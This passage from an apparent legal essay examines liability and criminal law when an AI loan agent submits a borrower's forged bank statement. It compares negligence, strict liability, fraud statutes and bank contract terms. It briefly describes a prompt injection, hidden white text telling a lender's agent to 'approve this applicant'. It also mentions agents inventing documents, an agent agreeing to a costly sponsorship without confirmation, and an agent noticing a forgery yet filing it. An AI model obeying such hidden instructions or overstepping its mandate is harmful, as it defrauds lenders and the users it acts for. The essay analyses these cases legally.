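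A deployer can't excuse a missing check by showing that its competitors skip it too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Even if the deployer was careless, the lender must show that proper checks would have prevented the loss. If the forgery would have passed any check a reasonable business would have run, the deployer's failure to run one made no difference. The lender might prove its case by running the saved file through the checks that were on sale at the time. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce accepts experiments of this kind as evidence and thinks a court could draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant had failed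 to keep relevant records. A deployer that deleted the borrower's file might therefore make the lender's case easier to prove.

The lender's own software may have missed the forgery too. If either check would have stopped the loan, the loss happened only because both failed, so the deployer's failure was a cause in the ordinary sense. The lender wouldn't need the special rule that Mishcon de Reya describes for cases in which several careless parties contributed to the same harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. The lender's own carelessness would, however, reduce its damages.

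### Britain's failure-to-prevent-fraud offence

Parliament has already made it a crime for large organisations to do too little to stop fraud. Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since 1 September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits a fraud offence intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any manager knew about the fraud.

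An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Many start-ups offering loan agents would be too small. An organisation's associated persons are its employees, agents and subsidiaries, and anyone else who performs services for it or on its behalf. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

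The borrower is probably not an associated person. She receives services from the deployer and performs none for it, so her fraud does not make the deployer guilty, however poor its checks. The AI agent performs services for the deployer and is its agent in everyday speech, but the Act refers to persons, and software is not a person and could not commit the underlying fraud. The developer is a legal person, but it supplied a model and did not defraud anyone.

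A prosecution becomes possible once somebody on the deployer's side joins in the fraud. Suppose a helpdesk employee sees that the borrower has edited the balance and tells her how to resubmit it so that the lender won't notice. Employees are associated persons, and the Act covers those who help with a fraud as well as those who commit it. The employee's intention to benefit the borrower would be enough, because she is a client to whom he provides the deployer's services. The same might be true if the deployer pays a freelance broker to recruit borrowers and the broker coaches them to inflate their savings.

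The offence is therefore aimed at fraud by an organisation's own people, but its defence could still be a model for a law about fraud by customers. Home Office guidance on the offence groups reasonable procedures under headings such as risk assessment, due diligence, and monitoring and review, and says they should be proportionate to the risk. An organisation that never considered how people might commit fraud would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

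### Rules written for AI agents

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sees it as a rejection of the idea that an AI's autonomous action breaks the chain of accountability. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

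AB 316 makes little difference to the loan example, because the deployer can still make its best argument, that the borrower lied. The statute would matter more if the agent had invented the third month of statements, because the deployer could not then defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. AB 316 only removes a defence, so a Californian lender would still have to establish a duty.

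British regulators are also relying on existing law for now. On 30 October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which coordinates their work. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) says the statement covers the regulators' current work on personal AI agents and how existing law and regulation apply to these agents. A follow-up letter of 16 November (DRCF, 2026) tells ministers what the regulators expect of firms bringing these products to market. A loan agent that works for borrowers could well count as a personal agent. A regulator's expectations do not by themselves give a lender a right to damages, but a court might use them to decide what a careful firm would have done.

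Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that would define reasonable care in terms of how a company builds its agent. The standard has four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- It regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
- The company that controls the system keeps tamper-evident logs.

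In one of Yao's examples, a user asked his agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. A request for confirmation would have prevented that, but it would not protect the lender, because the borrower would confirm. Checking the agent against the borrower's goals would not help either, since her goal is to deceive the lender. Two other parts of the standard could help. Yao suggests verifying sources before an agent makes factual claims, which might include confirming a balance with the bank. Yao would also let courts draw adverse inferences from missing logs. A version of the standard meant to protect third parties would have to centre on verifying sources.

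### Two trades that handle clients' documents

Tax advisers and banks have long dealt with false documents, and each trade has a written rule on how far to trust the documents it receives.

US Treasury Department Circular 230 governs people who represent taxpayers before the tax authority. Under section 10.34(d), an adviser may generally rely in good faith, without verification, on information from a client. But the adviser may not ignore the implications of that information or of what the adviser actually knows, and must make reasonable inquiries if the information appears incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent with an important fact.

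Banks that handle letters of credit work under a narrower rule. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller when the seller presents certain documents, such as an invoice and a bill of lading. Most letters of credit incorporate UCP 600, a set of rules from the International Chamber of Commerce. Under Article 14, the bank must decide from the documents alone whether they appear "on their face" to comply, and it has at most five banking days to do so. The data in one document must not conflict with the data in another. Under Article 34, the bank takes no responsibility for whether a document is genuine.

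The table applies both rules to the loan agent.

| The forged statement | Tax adviser's rule | Letter-of-credit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything else in the file | File it | File it |
| Names a different account holder from the application | Ask about it | Reject it |
| Has a running balance that doesn't add up | Ask about it | Probably file it, as examiners need not check detailed arithmetic |
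| Shows $60,000, though the borrower told the agent in the chat that she had almost no savings | Ask about it | File it, as the chat is not one of the documents |

Under either rule, a deployer could file a flawless forgery without being at fault. The rules differ most in how they treat what the user says in the chat. A bank's document examiner ignores everything outside the bundle of documents, while a tax adviser has to take into account what the client said earlier. The tax rule seems to fit a loan agent better, because the agent talks to the borrower and reads her documents in the same session.

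The bank's rule works because the parties agreed to it. A buyer who wants more protection can require a certificate from an independent inspector before the bank pays. A lender could similarly insist that the deployer obtain balances directly from applicants' banks, but a lender that has no contract with the deployer has not agreed to bear the risk of forgery.

The tax rule needs some adjustment too. A tax adviser who notices an odd figure normally starts by asking the client, who may have made a mistake. A borrower who forged a statement can invent an explanation or upload a better forgery. To make reasonable inquiries, a loan agent might therefore have to ask somebody else, such as the borrower's bank. The tax rule is also disciplinary, and an adviser is generally penalised only for breaking it wilfully, recklessly or through gross incompetence. It describes careful conduct well, but it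 does not establish that an adviser who falls short owes damages to strangers.

### What a reasonableness standard demands

The best argument for this view is that a deployer cannot meet the standard by not looking. A manager who leaves a report unopened, or never buys the software that would have produced it, may avoid knowing about a particular forgery, but in a negligence claim the court examines that choice. Unlike the liquidators in *Stanford*, the lender does not need to identify a dishonest individual if the deployer owed it a duty.

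The usual objection is that nobody can say in advance what the standard requires. IMDA's working group found it difficult to say what level of safeguards would be reasonable. A deployer might buy a respectable document-checking product that misses one forgery, and an expert might then testify that a different product would have caught it. An altered digit also looks obvious once the forgery is enlarged on a courtroom screen. A small company worried about this may turn away self-employed applicants whose papers are untidy but genuine.

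Defenders of the standard can point to published guidance. The Taskforce expects courts to look at industry guidance when setting the standard of care, and Mishcon de Reya notes that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already published guidance on AI. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA tells businesses to monitor their agents and fix problems quickly. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* lists restricted access, monitoring, phased deployment and human approval of high-risk actions among the recommended practices.

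This reply is only partly convincing. Most of the guidance concerns agents that malfunction or come under attack, and a deployer could follow all of it and still file the borrower's statement without comparing it with anything. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a deployer that follows common practice may also still be liable. The tax rule is a better answer to the objection, because it can be stated in two sentences and advisers can apply it without knowing the latest techniques for detecting forgeries. An inconsistency in what the agent has already read is a fairly clear reason to ask questions, although relying on such inconsistencies would not catch good forgeries.

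Legislators can make the duty more precise where fraud or error is common. American tax preparers who claim certain credits for clients, including the earned income tax credit for lower-paid workers, must complete a checklist, record their inquiries and keep copies of the documents they relied on, and they face a penalty for each failure. With a similar list for loan agents, a deployer would know what to do before it files a statement, but forgers could also read the list to learn which checks they need to pass.

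## The view that a deployer should pay whatever it knew

A deployer with excellent checks can still file a forgery. In an earlier example, the loan company phoned the bank named on the statement, and a clerk there confirmed the balance by mistake. The company would owe nothing under the other four views, but under this one, a form of strict liability, it would owe the lender $40,000 without any finding that it was to blame.

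### Why a careful company might pay

The deployer earns a fee on every application, including the fraudulent ones. Supporters of strict liability argue that it should therefore bear the losses its business predictably causes, much as it pays for its servers. It can also spread those losses across all applications. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 applications a month are forged and one in ten forgeries costs a lender $40,000, so losses total $800,000 a month. The deployer could recover that by charging $80 more per application.

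A deployer that has to pay for these losses has a reason to reduce them. The check in the earlier example costs $2 a statement and catches 150 of the 200 forgeries, which would cut the average loss to $20 an application. The deployer would buy it even if no judge had decided that a reasonable business should, and would keep adding checks until the next one cost more than it saved. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

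The lender's case would also be simpler, because the lender would not need to find out who left an alert unread, or why. It would still have to prove that the statement was false and that it would have refused the loan if it had known the real balance, since some borrowers who forge statements default for unrelated reasons, such as losing a job.

English law already has a rule like this for some forged documents. In *Starkey v Bank of England* (1903), one of two brothers forged the other's signature on a power of attorney and gave it to a stockbroker, who used it to get the Bank to transfer government stock that the brothers owned jointly. The Bank had to make good the innocent brother's loss. The House of Lords held that the stockbroker had to reimburse the Bank, even though he had acted in good faith, because by presenting the document he had impliedly promised that he had the owners' authority.

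The loan company's implied promise is narrower. The borrower did instruct the agent, so the deployer has the authority it appears to have, and only the figures are false. A court would have to extend the promise beyond the client's authority to cover the truth of the client's documents. That would alarm solicitors, brokers and anyone else whose work involves forwarding documents.

The argument about spreading losses has also influenced a court. Dreamvar, a small property company, paid £1.1 million for a London house to a fraudster posing as its owner. The High Court found in 2016 that Dreamvar's solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, had not been negligent but had acted in breach of trust, because they paid out money they held for a genuine purchase. The judge declined to excuse the breach, largely because the solicitors had insurance and the loss would be disastrous for Dreamvar. The Court of Appeal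 upheld that result in 2018 and held the seller's solicitors liable as well. But insurance affected only whether to excuse the breach, and did not create the solicitors' duty.

Dreamvar had bought one house, whereas a mortgage lender makes thousands of loans and charges interest partly to cover defaults. The lender may therefore be better able to spread a $40,000 loss than a start-up that runs a loan agent. The argument for making the deployer pay is much stronger when the loss falls on a landlord with a single flat who accepted a tenant because an AI agent submitted a forged payslip.

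### Proposals from Singapore and from Krook

IMDA's working group discussed how strict liability might operate when several companies are involved with one agent. The law could let a victim claim against any member of a defined group, such as the model developer, the company that built the agent and the deployer. The companies would then divide the cost, partly according to how much control each had. Because technical evidence could slow that division, the law might instead name one company to pay first, chosen for its ability to pay or its closeness to the victim, and let it recover contributions from the others later. The working group expected that defining the group of companies and choosing the first payer would both be complex.

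In the loan example, the deployer is a fairly easy choice for first payer, because the lender can see which company's agent sent the application but may not know whose model it ran on. The deployer could then seek a share from the developer if, for instance, the model had skipped a check that the deployer had told it to run.

Some members of the group favoured strict liability because victims would not have to trace a fault through training, system design and deployment. They also thought it would encourage companies to limit what their agents do. Others worried that the liability would have no clear limit. The law has mostly applied strict liability to defective products and hazardous activities, whose scope is fairly clear, but harm from an AI agent may spread widely and unpredictably. Firms might therefore stay out of some markets.

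That worry applies less to the loan agent, because a lender can hardly lose much more than it lent. But forgeries may come in batches. A new technique that gets past the deployer's check once could get past it in every file, so one bad month might cost many times as much as an average month.

The group also discussed *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences. Users might become careless, and the law would treat companies that invested in testing and safeguards the same as those that did not. The second objection is only partly right, because although every company would pay for the forgeries it missed, on the figures above a deployer with the check would pay $20 an application and one without it would pay $80. Some of the group also thought it fair to charge a careful company, since it released the agent knowing that agents are unpredictable.

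As a middle ground, the paper suggests limiting strict liability to particular high-risk uses or consumer services, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The lender is one step away, and an investor who bought the loan from it before the borrower defaulted would be two steps away.

Krook would use strict liability in criminal law. Users, and the people agents hire to do tasks, would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an agent's guardrails would be an offence based on intent. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks, and would have corporate governance duties. Krook also considers punishing the agent itself but finds this impractical.

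These proposals would do little for the lender. A criminal fine normally goes to the state, one bad loan is hardly a systemic risk, and the proposals are aimed at developers rather than deployers. If everyone knows that agents sometimes make things up, the proposals could also be harsh on honest users, such as a borrower whose agent invented a statement.

### Britain's refunds for payment fraud

Britain offers some evidence of what firms do when they must pay regardless of fault. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The victim's bank pays the refund and recovers half of it from the bank that received the money. Neither can avoid paying by showing that it took reasonable care.

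The rules cap each refund at £85,000 and let the bank deduct up to £100. A bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud, or who claimed more than 13 months after the last payment. It can also refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, unless the customer was vulnerable. The scheme does not cover international payments or ordinary disputes with genuine sellers.

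The scheme covers only consumers, charities and very small businesses that have been tricked into paying fraudsters, so it does not protect a mortgage lender whose borrower shows it forged papers. Even if it did, the banks would pay the refund and the deployer would pay nothing.

The banks have mostly paid, and quickly. In the first nine months they resolved 84 per cent of claims within five business days, according to *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which wrote the rules. Victims got back 89 per cent of the money they lost to reimbursable scams in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures the PSR (2026) updated in July. Refunds came to £72.6 million that quarter, the most since the scheme began, and £249.6 million over 12 months. Before the scheme, a victim's chances of a refund depended heavily on which bank they used,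 as Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) describes.

Supporters of strict liability also expect it to prevent fraud. In an independent evaluation commissioned by the PSR, the consultancy Frontier Economics compared fraud before and after the refund rule took effect. Its *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that APP losses through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) adds that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most. This is what one would expect if the cost of refunds motivated them.

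Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes the refund rule as a significant reason for the banks' efforts to improve, but not the only one. The PSR had also been publishing how individual banks performed, which may have embarrassed some of them into acting.

It is also unclear whether the fall has lasted, because the evaluation covers only the scheme's first year. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that UK Finance, the banking trade body, put APP losses at £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22 per cent on a year earlier. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because, as the PSR explains, Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim. There is fairly good evidence that firms respond to strict liability, but weaker evidence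 that fraud stays down.

The banks object that they are paying for other companies' failures. Two-thirds of APP scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud* (2026), and UK Finance wants stronger obligations on technology and telecoms companies. A deployer that had to pay for every forgery could make the same complaint about a lender that never looked at the statement.

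A payer that uses an AI agent may also have trouble getting a refund, as in RUSI's example of the small business whose agent pays a fraudster's invoice. A separate British rule makes banks refund payments the customer did not authorise. But a customer can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the business authorised the payment when it gave the agent the job. The APP scheme may not cover deceived software, so RUSI thinks the business might not get a refund under either rule.

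Much may depend on what the business allowed the agent to do, since permission to pay existing suppliers using verified account details is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. In *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, Coyle identifies the same gap and warns that it would leave customers or payment firms with losses that autonomous systems caused. A strict liability law for loan agents could avoid the problem by applying whenever the agent submitted a false document, whether or not anyone was deceived.

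### Product liability and the SAFE AI Act

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to software, but in a form that does little to help the lender. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. In some circumstances it also lets a court presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

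However, as Coyle notes, the directive leaves out purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, and only individuals can claim. The lender is a company and has lost only money, so it is excluded on both grounds. The landlord with one flat is an individual but has also lost only money. Both would have to rely on national law, where they would usually face the problem of proving fault again.

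The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That clause might cover a month of figures that the agent invented, but probably not the borrower's own forgery, because the agent did what its makers intended when it filed the statement she gave it. The clause is also aimed at developers, so a separate company that only ran the loan agent might not be liable under it.

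### Contracts that make the customer pay

While legislators consider making AI companies pay, several American banks have written terms that place the loss on their own customers. In November, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that covers outside AI agents but not Citi's own AI tools. If a customer gives such an agent access to an account, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorised by the customer, even if the agent ignored its instructions. The same applies if the agent leaks the customer's login details and someone else uses them.

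Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says more cautiously that the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a blog post that relies on TechCrunch's reporting, says that PNC changed its terms in mid-November and that Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. The post also says that JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October.

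Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise. Citi said in October that it did not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, so its new terms mainly concern customers who give agents access anyway.

These terms also impose a form of strict liability, but on the customer. They may not be fully enforceable, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits how much American consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank cannot remove that protection by contract. The clause on leaked login details seems especially open to challenge, since the customer has not authorised a thief who finds their password.

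Citi's terms also cover information an agent gives the bank. If the borrower already banked with Citi and her agent applied for a loan through her online account, Citi could hold her responsible for the whole application, including a month of figures the agent invented. But the terms would give Citi no claim against the deployer, which never agreed to them.

A deployer could copy the banks and require borrowers to repay any compensation it owed to lenders. This would achieve little against a forger with no money, and could be unfair to an honest borrower whose agent invented a page. IMDA's group expected stronger companies to shift liability to weaker ones under any regime. For example, a large developer might make a small deployer promise to cover all its losses. The EU directive addresses part of this problem by barring companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured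 people. A strict liability law for AI agents would probably need a similar rule, at least for victims who had no chance to negotiate.

### Whether lenders would become careless

If the deployer pays for every forged statement, the lender has less reason to phone the borrower's bank. It could approve doubtful loans faster, keep the interest on loans that are repaid and bill the deployer for the defaults. It might also search the file of every borrower who defaulted for an altered digit.

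Critics made a similar prediction about British bank customers, but the evaluation of the refund scheme found no evidence of significant moral hazard, according to A&O Shearman. This is only mildly reassuring about lenders. Being defrauded is distressing and a refund is not certain, so few people would stop being careful because the scheme exists. But a lender that handles thousands of applications can calculate what each check costs and drop checks once somebody else bears the loss.

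The law could reduce a careless lender's compensation, as it does in negligence claims. That would give the lender a reason to keep checking documents, but a court would again have to decide what a reasonable business should have done. The court would at least be examining the lender, which has its own records and can explain them.

Another answer is to split the loss equally, as the British banks do. With $20,000 of its own money at stake, the lender would still have a reason to look at the statement. But each side gains only half the benefit of any check it pays for. Suppose a better check cost $60 an application and prevented the whole average loss of $80. It would be worth buying, but neither the deployer nor the lender would buy it alone, because each would save only $40. They could agree to share the cost, which is easier if they already have a contract.

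If the deployer's liability were instead capped at $10,000 a loan, the lender would have $30,000 at stake on this one and a strong reason to check it, but might approve loans of $10,000 or less without checking. The British cap of £85,000 does little to encourage caution, because it covers the great majority of claims in full. It mainly protects the banks from a few very large claims.

Neither a cap nor a split helps the lender if the deployer has no money. Ralo, the AI mortgage broker, raised $2.9 million. A start-up with the same capital would run out of money in less than four months if it had to pay lenders $800,000 a month and could not raise its fees. Legislators could require deployers to carry insurance, as many countries do for drivers. Before setting the premium, an insurer would want to know how many forgeries a deployer's checks catch, and it might refuse to cover a deployer that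 did no checks.

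## Whether software can be deceived in law

All five views assume that the borrower defrauded the lender. That is easy to accept if a human underwriter reads her forged statement. But if the lender also uses an AI agent, her agent can send the statement to the lender's agent, which approves the loan without a person reading it. Under older law, this might have given her a defence. An English judge in 1903 defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false", and on the traditional view a machine doesn't believe anything.

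### How English law closed the gap

When a cheat got an object from a machine, prosecutors could charge theft, which does not require deception. In *R v Hands* (1887), putting a brass disc into a vending machine to get a cigarette was larceny. Theft did not cover a cheat who got a service. In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), a motorist left an automatic car park without paying after somebody else raised the barrier. Prosecutors charged him with a deception offence and lost. Lawyers came to cite the case for the rule that deception requires a human mind, although it is weak authority because the motorist hadn't told the machine anything false.

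In *R v Preddy* (1996), the House of Lords quashed the convictions of men who had lied on mortgage applications. They had been charged with obtaining property belonging to another, but an electronic transfer creates a new credit in the borrower's own bank account, and that credit never belonged to the lender. Parliament quickly created an offence of obtaining a money transfer, but the offence still required deception. In *Re Holmes* (2004), the High Court accepted the prevailing opinion that a machine cannot be deceived in law.

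The Fraud Act 2006 removed the difficulty in two ways. The offence in section 2 depends on what the defendant represents and intends, so nobody has to believe the lie or lose money. Section 2(5) adds that a person can make a representation by submitting it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications", whether or not a human is involved. One of the main targets of that subsection was people who enter other people's card details into payment machines.

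The loan agent is also a system designed to receive communications, so the borrower arguably commits fraud as soon as she uploads the statement, before the lender has received anything, if she intends the upload to get her the loan. On that reading, a prosecutor would not need the innocent-agent doctrine.

She probably commits a second offence. Section 3 of the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 covers anyone who uses an instrument they know or believe to be false, intending somebody to accept it as genuine and, as a result, act to their own or another person's prejudice. Under section 10(3), inducing somebody to accept an instrument as genuine includes inducing a machine to respond as if it were genuine. Section 10(4) then treats the intended result of the machine's response as prejudicial, so the prosecution does not have to prove prejudice separately.

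This Act covers only documents that are false about their own origin. The bank statement qualifies because it appears to come from the bank in terms the bank never used. If the borrower had merely typed a false salary into the application form, she would have committed fraud but not forgery. The Act also requires the information to be recorded or stored. In *R v Gold* (1988), the House of Lords held that two hackers who entered other people's passwords into a computer network were not guilty of forgery, because the system held each password only while checking it. An uploaded PDF that stays on a server should not raise that problem.

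A lender that wants its $40,000 back has to sue for deceit, which requires the false statement to have influenced the claimant. *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007) suggests that influencing the claimant's software is enough. Renault offered discounts to members of an airline pilots' association, and an intermediary used the discount code to order cars for non-members. Renault's computer system processed the orders automatically. The judge held that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant, if the claimant had set it up so that it would have handled the transaction differently if given the truth. A lender whose agent would have rejected the borrower's real balance fits that description well.

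### Australia and Germany

In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), a man had closed his account at a South Australian bank but kept the card. He used it to withdraw $200 from a cash machine that was offline and would pay anyone with a card and the matching PIN. He argued that the bank had consented to the withdrawal by programming the machine that way. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny. It held that the machine could not give the bank's consent, and that no legal principle required a court to treat it as a person with authority to decide.

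English legislation makes convictions possible by treating a machine's response like a person's. The Australian court also secured a conviction, but it did so by refusing to treat the machine like a person. Its reasoning works for banknotes but is hard to apply to a loan paid by bank transfer, because larceny concerns physical things.

Australian legislatures have since extended the meaning of deception. In New South Wales, deception under section 192B of the Crimes Act 1900 includes conduct that causes a computer to make a response the person is not authorised to cause. The borrower might argue that the lender authorised her to cause its agent to respond when it invited her to apply. *Kennison* helps to answer this argument, because programming a machine to pay in certain conditions is not the same as consenting to every payment it makes.

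Germany's ordinary fraud offence, section 263 of the Criminal Code, requires a person to be mistaken. Germany kept that offence and in 1986 added separate ones for computers. Section 263a, on computer fraud, covers someone who seeks an unlawful gain and causes another person a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing, for example by using incorrect or incomplete data. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice applied the section to invented debts claimed through the courts' automated payment-order system, which is close to sending a false balance to a lender's AI agent. The maximum sentence is normally five years, the same as for ordinary fraud.

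Under section 269, a person commits data forgery if, in order to deceive in legal dealings, they store, alter or use data that would amount to a forged document if someone could see it. Section 270 treats improperly influencing data processing as equivalent to deceiving someone, so section 269 can apply even if only software processes the file. German courts generally do not count an obvious photocopy as a document, which gives the borrower an argument she would lack in England. The forgery charge may depend on whether her PDF looks like an original statement or a scan of one, but she could be guilty of computer fraud either way.

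### Wire fraud and the two crypto cases

American federal law has no direct equivalent of section 2(5), but it may not need one. The wire fraud statute punishes anyone who devises a scheme to defraud, or to obtain money by false pretences, and uses electronic communications to carry it out. The scheme itself is the crime, so it can be complete even if the victim sees through the lie. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material, roughly meaning that it could influence the decision, but prosecutors need not prove that the victim relied on it or lost anything. The Court held in *Kousisis* (2025) that a defendant who obtains money through a material lie can be guilty without intending to cause a financial loss. The borrower can therefore be guilty even if she always meant to repay.

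Two recent prosecutions tested how far the statute covers people who trick automated systems. The first concerned Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that lent automatically against collateral. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He then used his inflated holdings as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' crypto, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Prosecutors said he did not intend to repay it. A jury convicted him in 2024 of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation.

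In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions, because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. He found that Eisenberg had not told the platform anything false, since the platform had measured the value of the collateral itself. Mango had no terms of service, and there was no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button meant promising to repay. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) had quoted a lawyer who made a similar point after the jury's verdict, that Eisenberg "didn't even lie to the machine".

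The ruling does not establish that everything a program permits is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other trading platforms by its effect on the wider market, not by Mango's code.

Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal. In a December 2025 filing, they argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide said borrowers had to pay interest. They also compared Mango's algorithm to the programs banks use to approve loan applications. No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported as of early December 2026.

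The second case involved the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who made $25 million in April 2023 at the expense of three traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The traders used bots that scan pending transactions for chances to buy a cryptocurrency just before someone else does and resell it at a profit. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes how the brothers set up more than a dozen validators, the computers that add new blocks of transactions to the blockchain. When one of their validators had its turn to add a block, they proposed bait transactions that led the bots to buy thinly traded crypto. The brothers then used an invalid signature to make a program called MEV-Boost reveal the block's contents, and changed their own purchases into sales. This left the bots with crypto they could not easily resell.

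In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the charges without more facts, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025) reports. The trial ended that November with a deadlocked jury. At a later hearing, the defence argued that the bait transactions included no promise about the order of transactions in the block, and that neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service. Prosecutors replied that almost every step was a trick, and that the bots' owners had testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow.

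Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she held that prosecutors had shown no material misrepresentation, and noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". The acquittal is probably final. Under *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked, because success would mean a second trial. They could appeal in Eisenberg's case because an appeal court can restore the jury's verdict.

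The reported reasons in both cases concern whether the defendant said anything false, not whether software can be deceived. These cases give the borrower little help, because her statement shows money she does not have. They were also decided by individual trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

They would be more useful to a loan applicant who borrowed $30,000 from her brother for a day and uploaded a genuine statement showing the temporary balance. Like Eisenberg, she could argue that the system had measured something real. That argument would fail if she lied on the application about where her savings came from, as she would probably have to for a mortgage. In England it is weaker even without such a lie, because the Fraud Act covers misleading representations as well as untrue ones.

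### The loan with a human or an AI underwriter

If the borrower knowingly uploads a forged statement, replacing the human underwriter with an AI agent probably doesn't make her innocent in any of these places, though in Germany it changes the main offence.

| Place | A human approves the loan | An AI agent approves it | The lender spots the forgery and refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Fraud and using a false instrument | The same offences | The same offences |
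| New South Wales | Fraud by deception | Fraud by deception, under the wider definition | At least attempted fraud |
| Germany | Fraud, and possibly data forgery | Computer fraud, and possibly data forgery | Attempted fraud or computer fraud, and possibly data forgery |
| United States (federal law) | Wire fraud and a false statement to a lender | Probably the same offences | Probably the same offences |

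The false-statement offence in the last row, section 1014 of Title 18 of the US Code, covers knowingly false statements made to influence "in any way" the action of a mortgage lender or another listed institution. An AI agent's approval is an action of the lender in any ordinary sense, so this may be the simplest federal charge. State laws vary, and those that still require a person to have believed the lie could fail to cover a lie told only to software.

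Many real loans will fall between the two versions. An AI agent might assess the documents, and an employee might then release the money for a list of approved applications without opening any of them. In England the employee's role makes no difference. A German court would have to decide whether the employee was mistaken about this loan. German courts have sometimes treated a general assumption that everything is in order as a mistake, which would allow a conviction for ordinary fraud. If the employee had no such belief and only carried out the software's decision, computer fraud would fit better.

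If the borrower gives the software an instruction instead of a false fact, it matters more whether a human or an AI reads the application. Suppose she adds "approve this applicant" in white text to a genuine bank statement. A human underwriter would not see the text, but the lender's agent might obey it. A command is neither true nor false, so it is not in itself a false representation. An English prosecutor could still argue that by uploading the file she implied that the bank had issued it in that form, or could charge her with using a false instrument. In Germany, section 263a also covers unauthorised ways of influencing data processing, which fits the hidden instruction quite closely. An American prosecutor would have to rely on the implied claim that the document was unaltered, and the borrower's lawyers would probably cite the Peraire-Bueno ruling.

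## Whether what the agent noticed counts as the deployer's knowledge

Suppose the loan agent writes in its log that the digits in the borrower's closing balance are in a different font from the rest of the page, then files the application anyway. No employee reads the log until the lender has lost $40,000 and its lawyers ask for the records.

A human clerk who made that note would have known that something was wrong, and a civil court would probably treat the brokerage that employed the clerk as knowing it too. It is harder to say whether an AI agent's deployer knew, because courts decide whose knowledge counts as a company's by using rules of *attribution* that judges developed for human beings.

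### Managers, employees and combined knowledge

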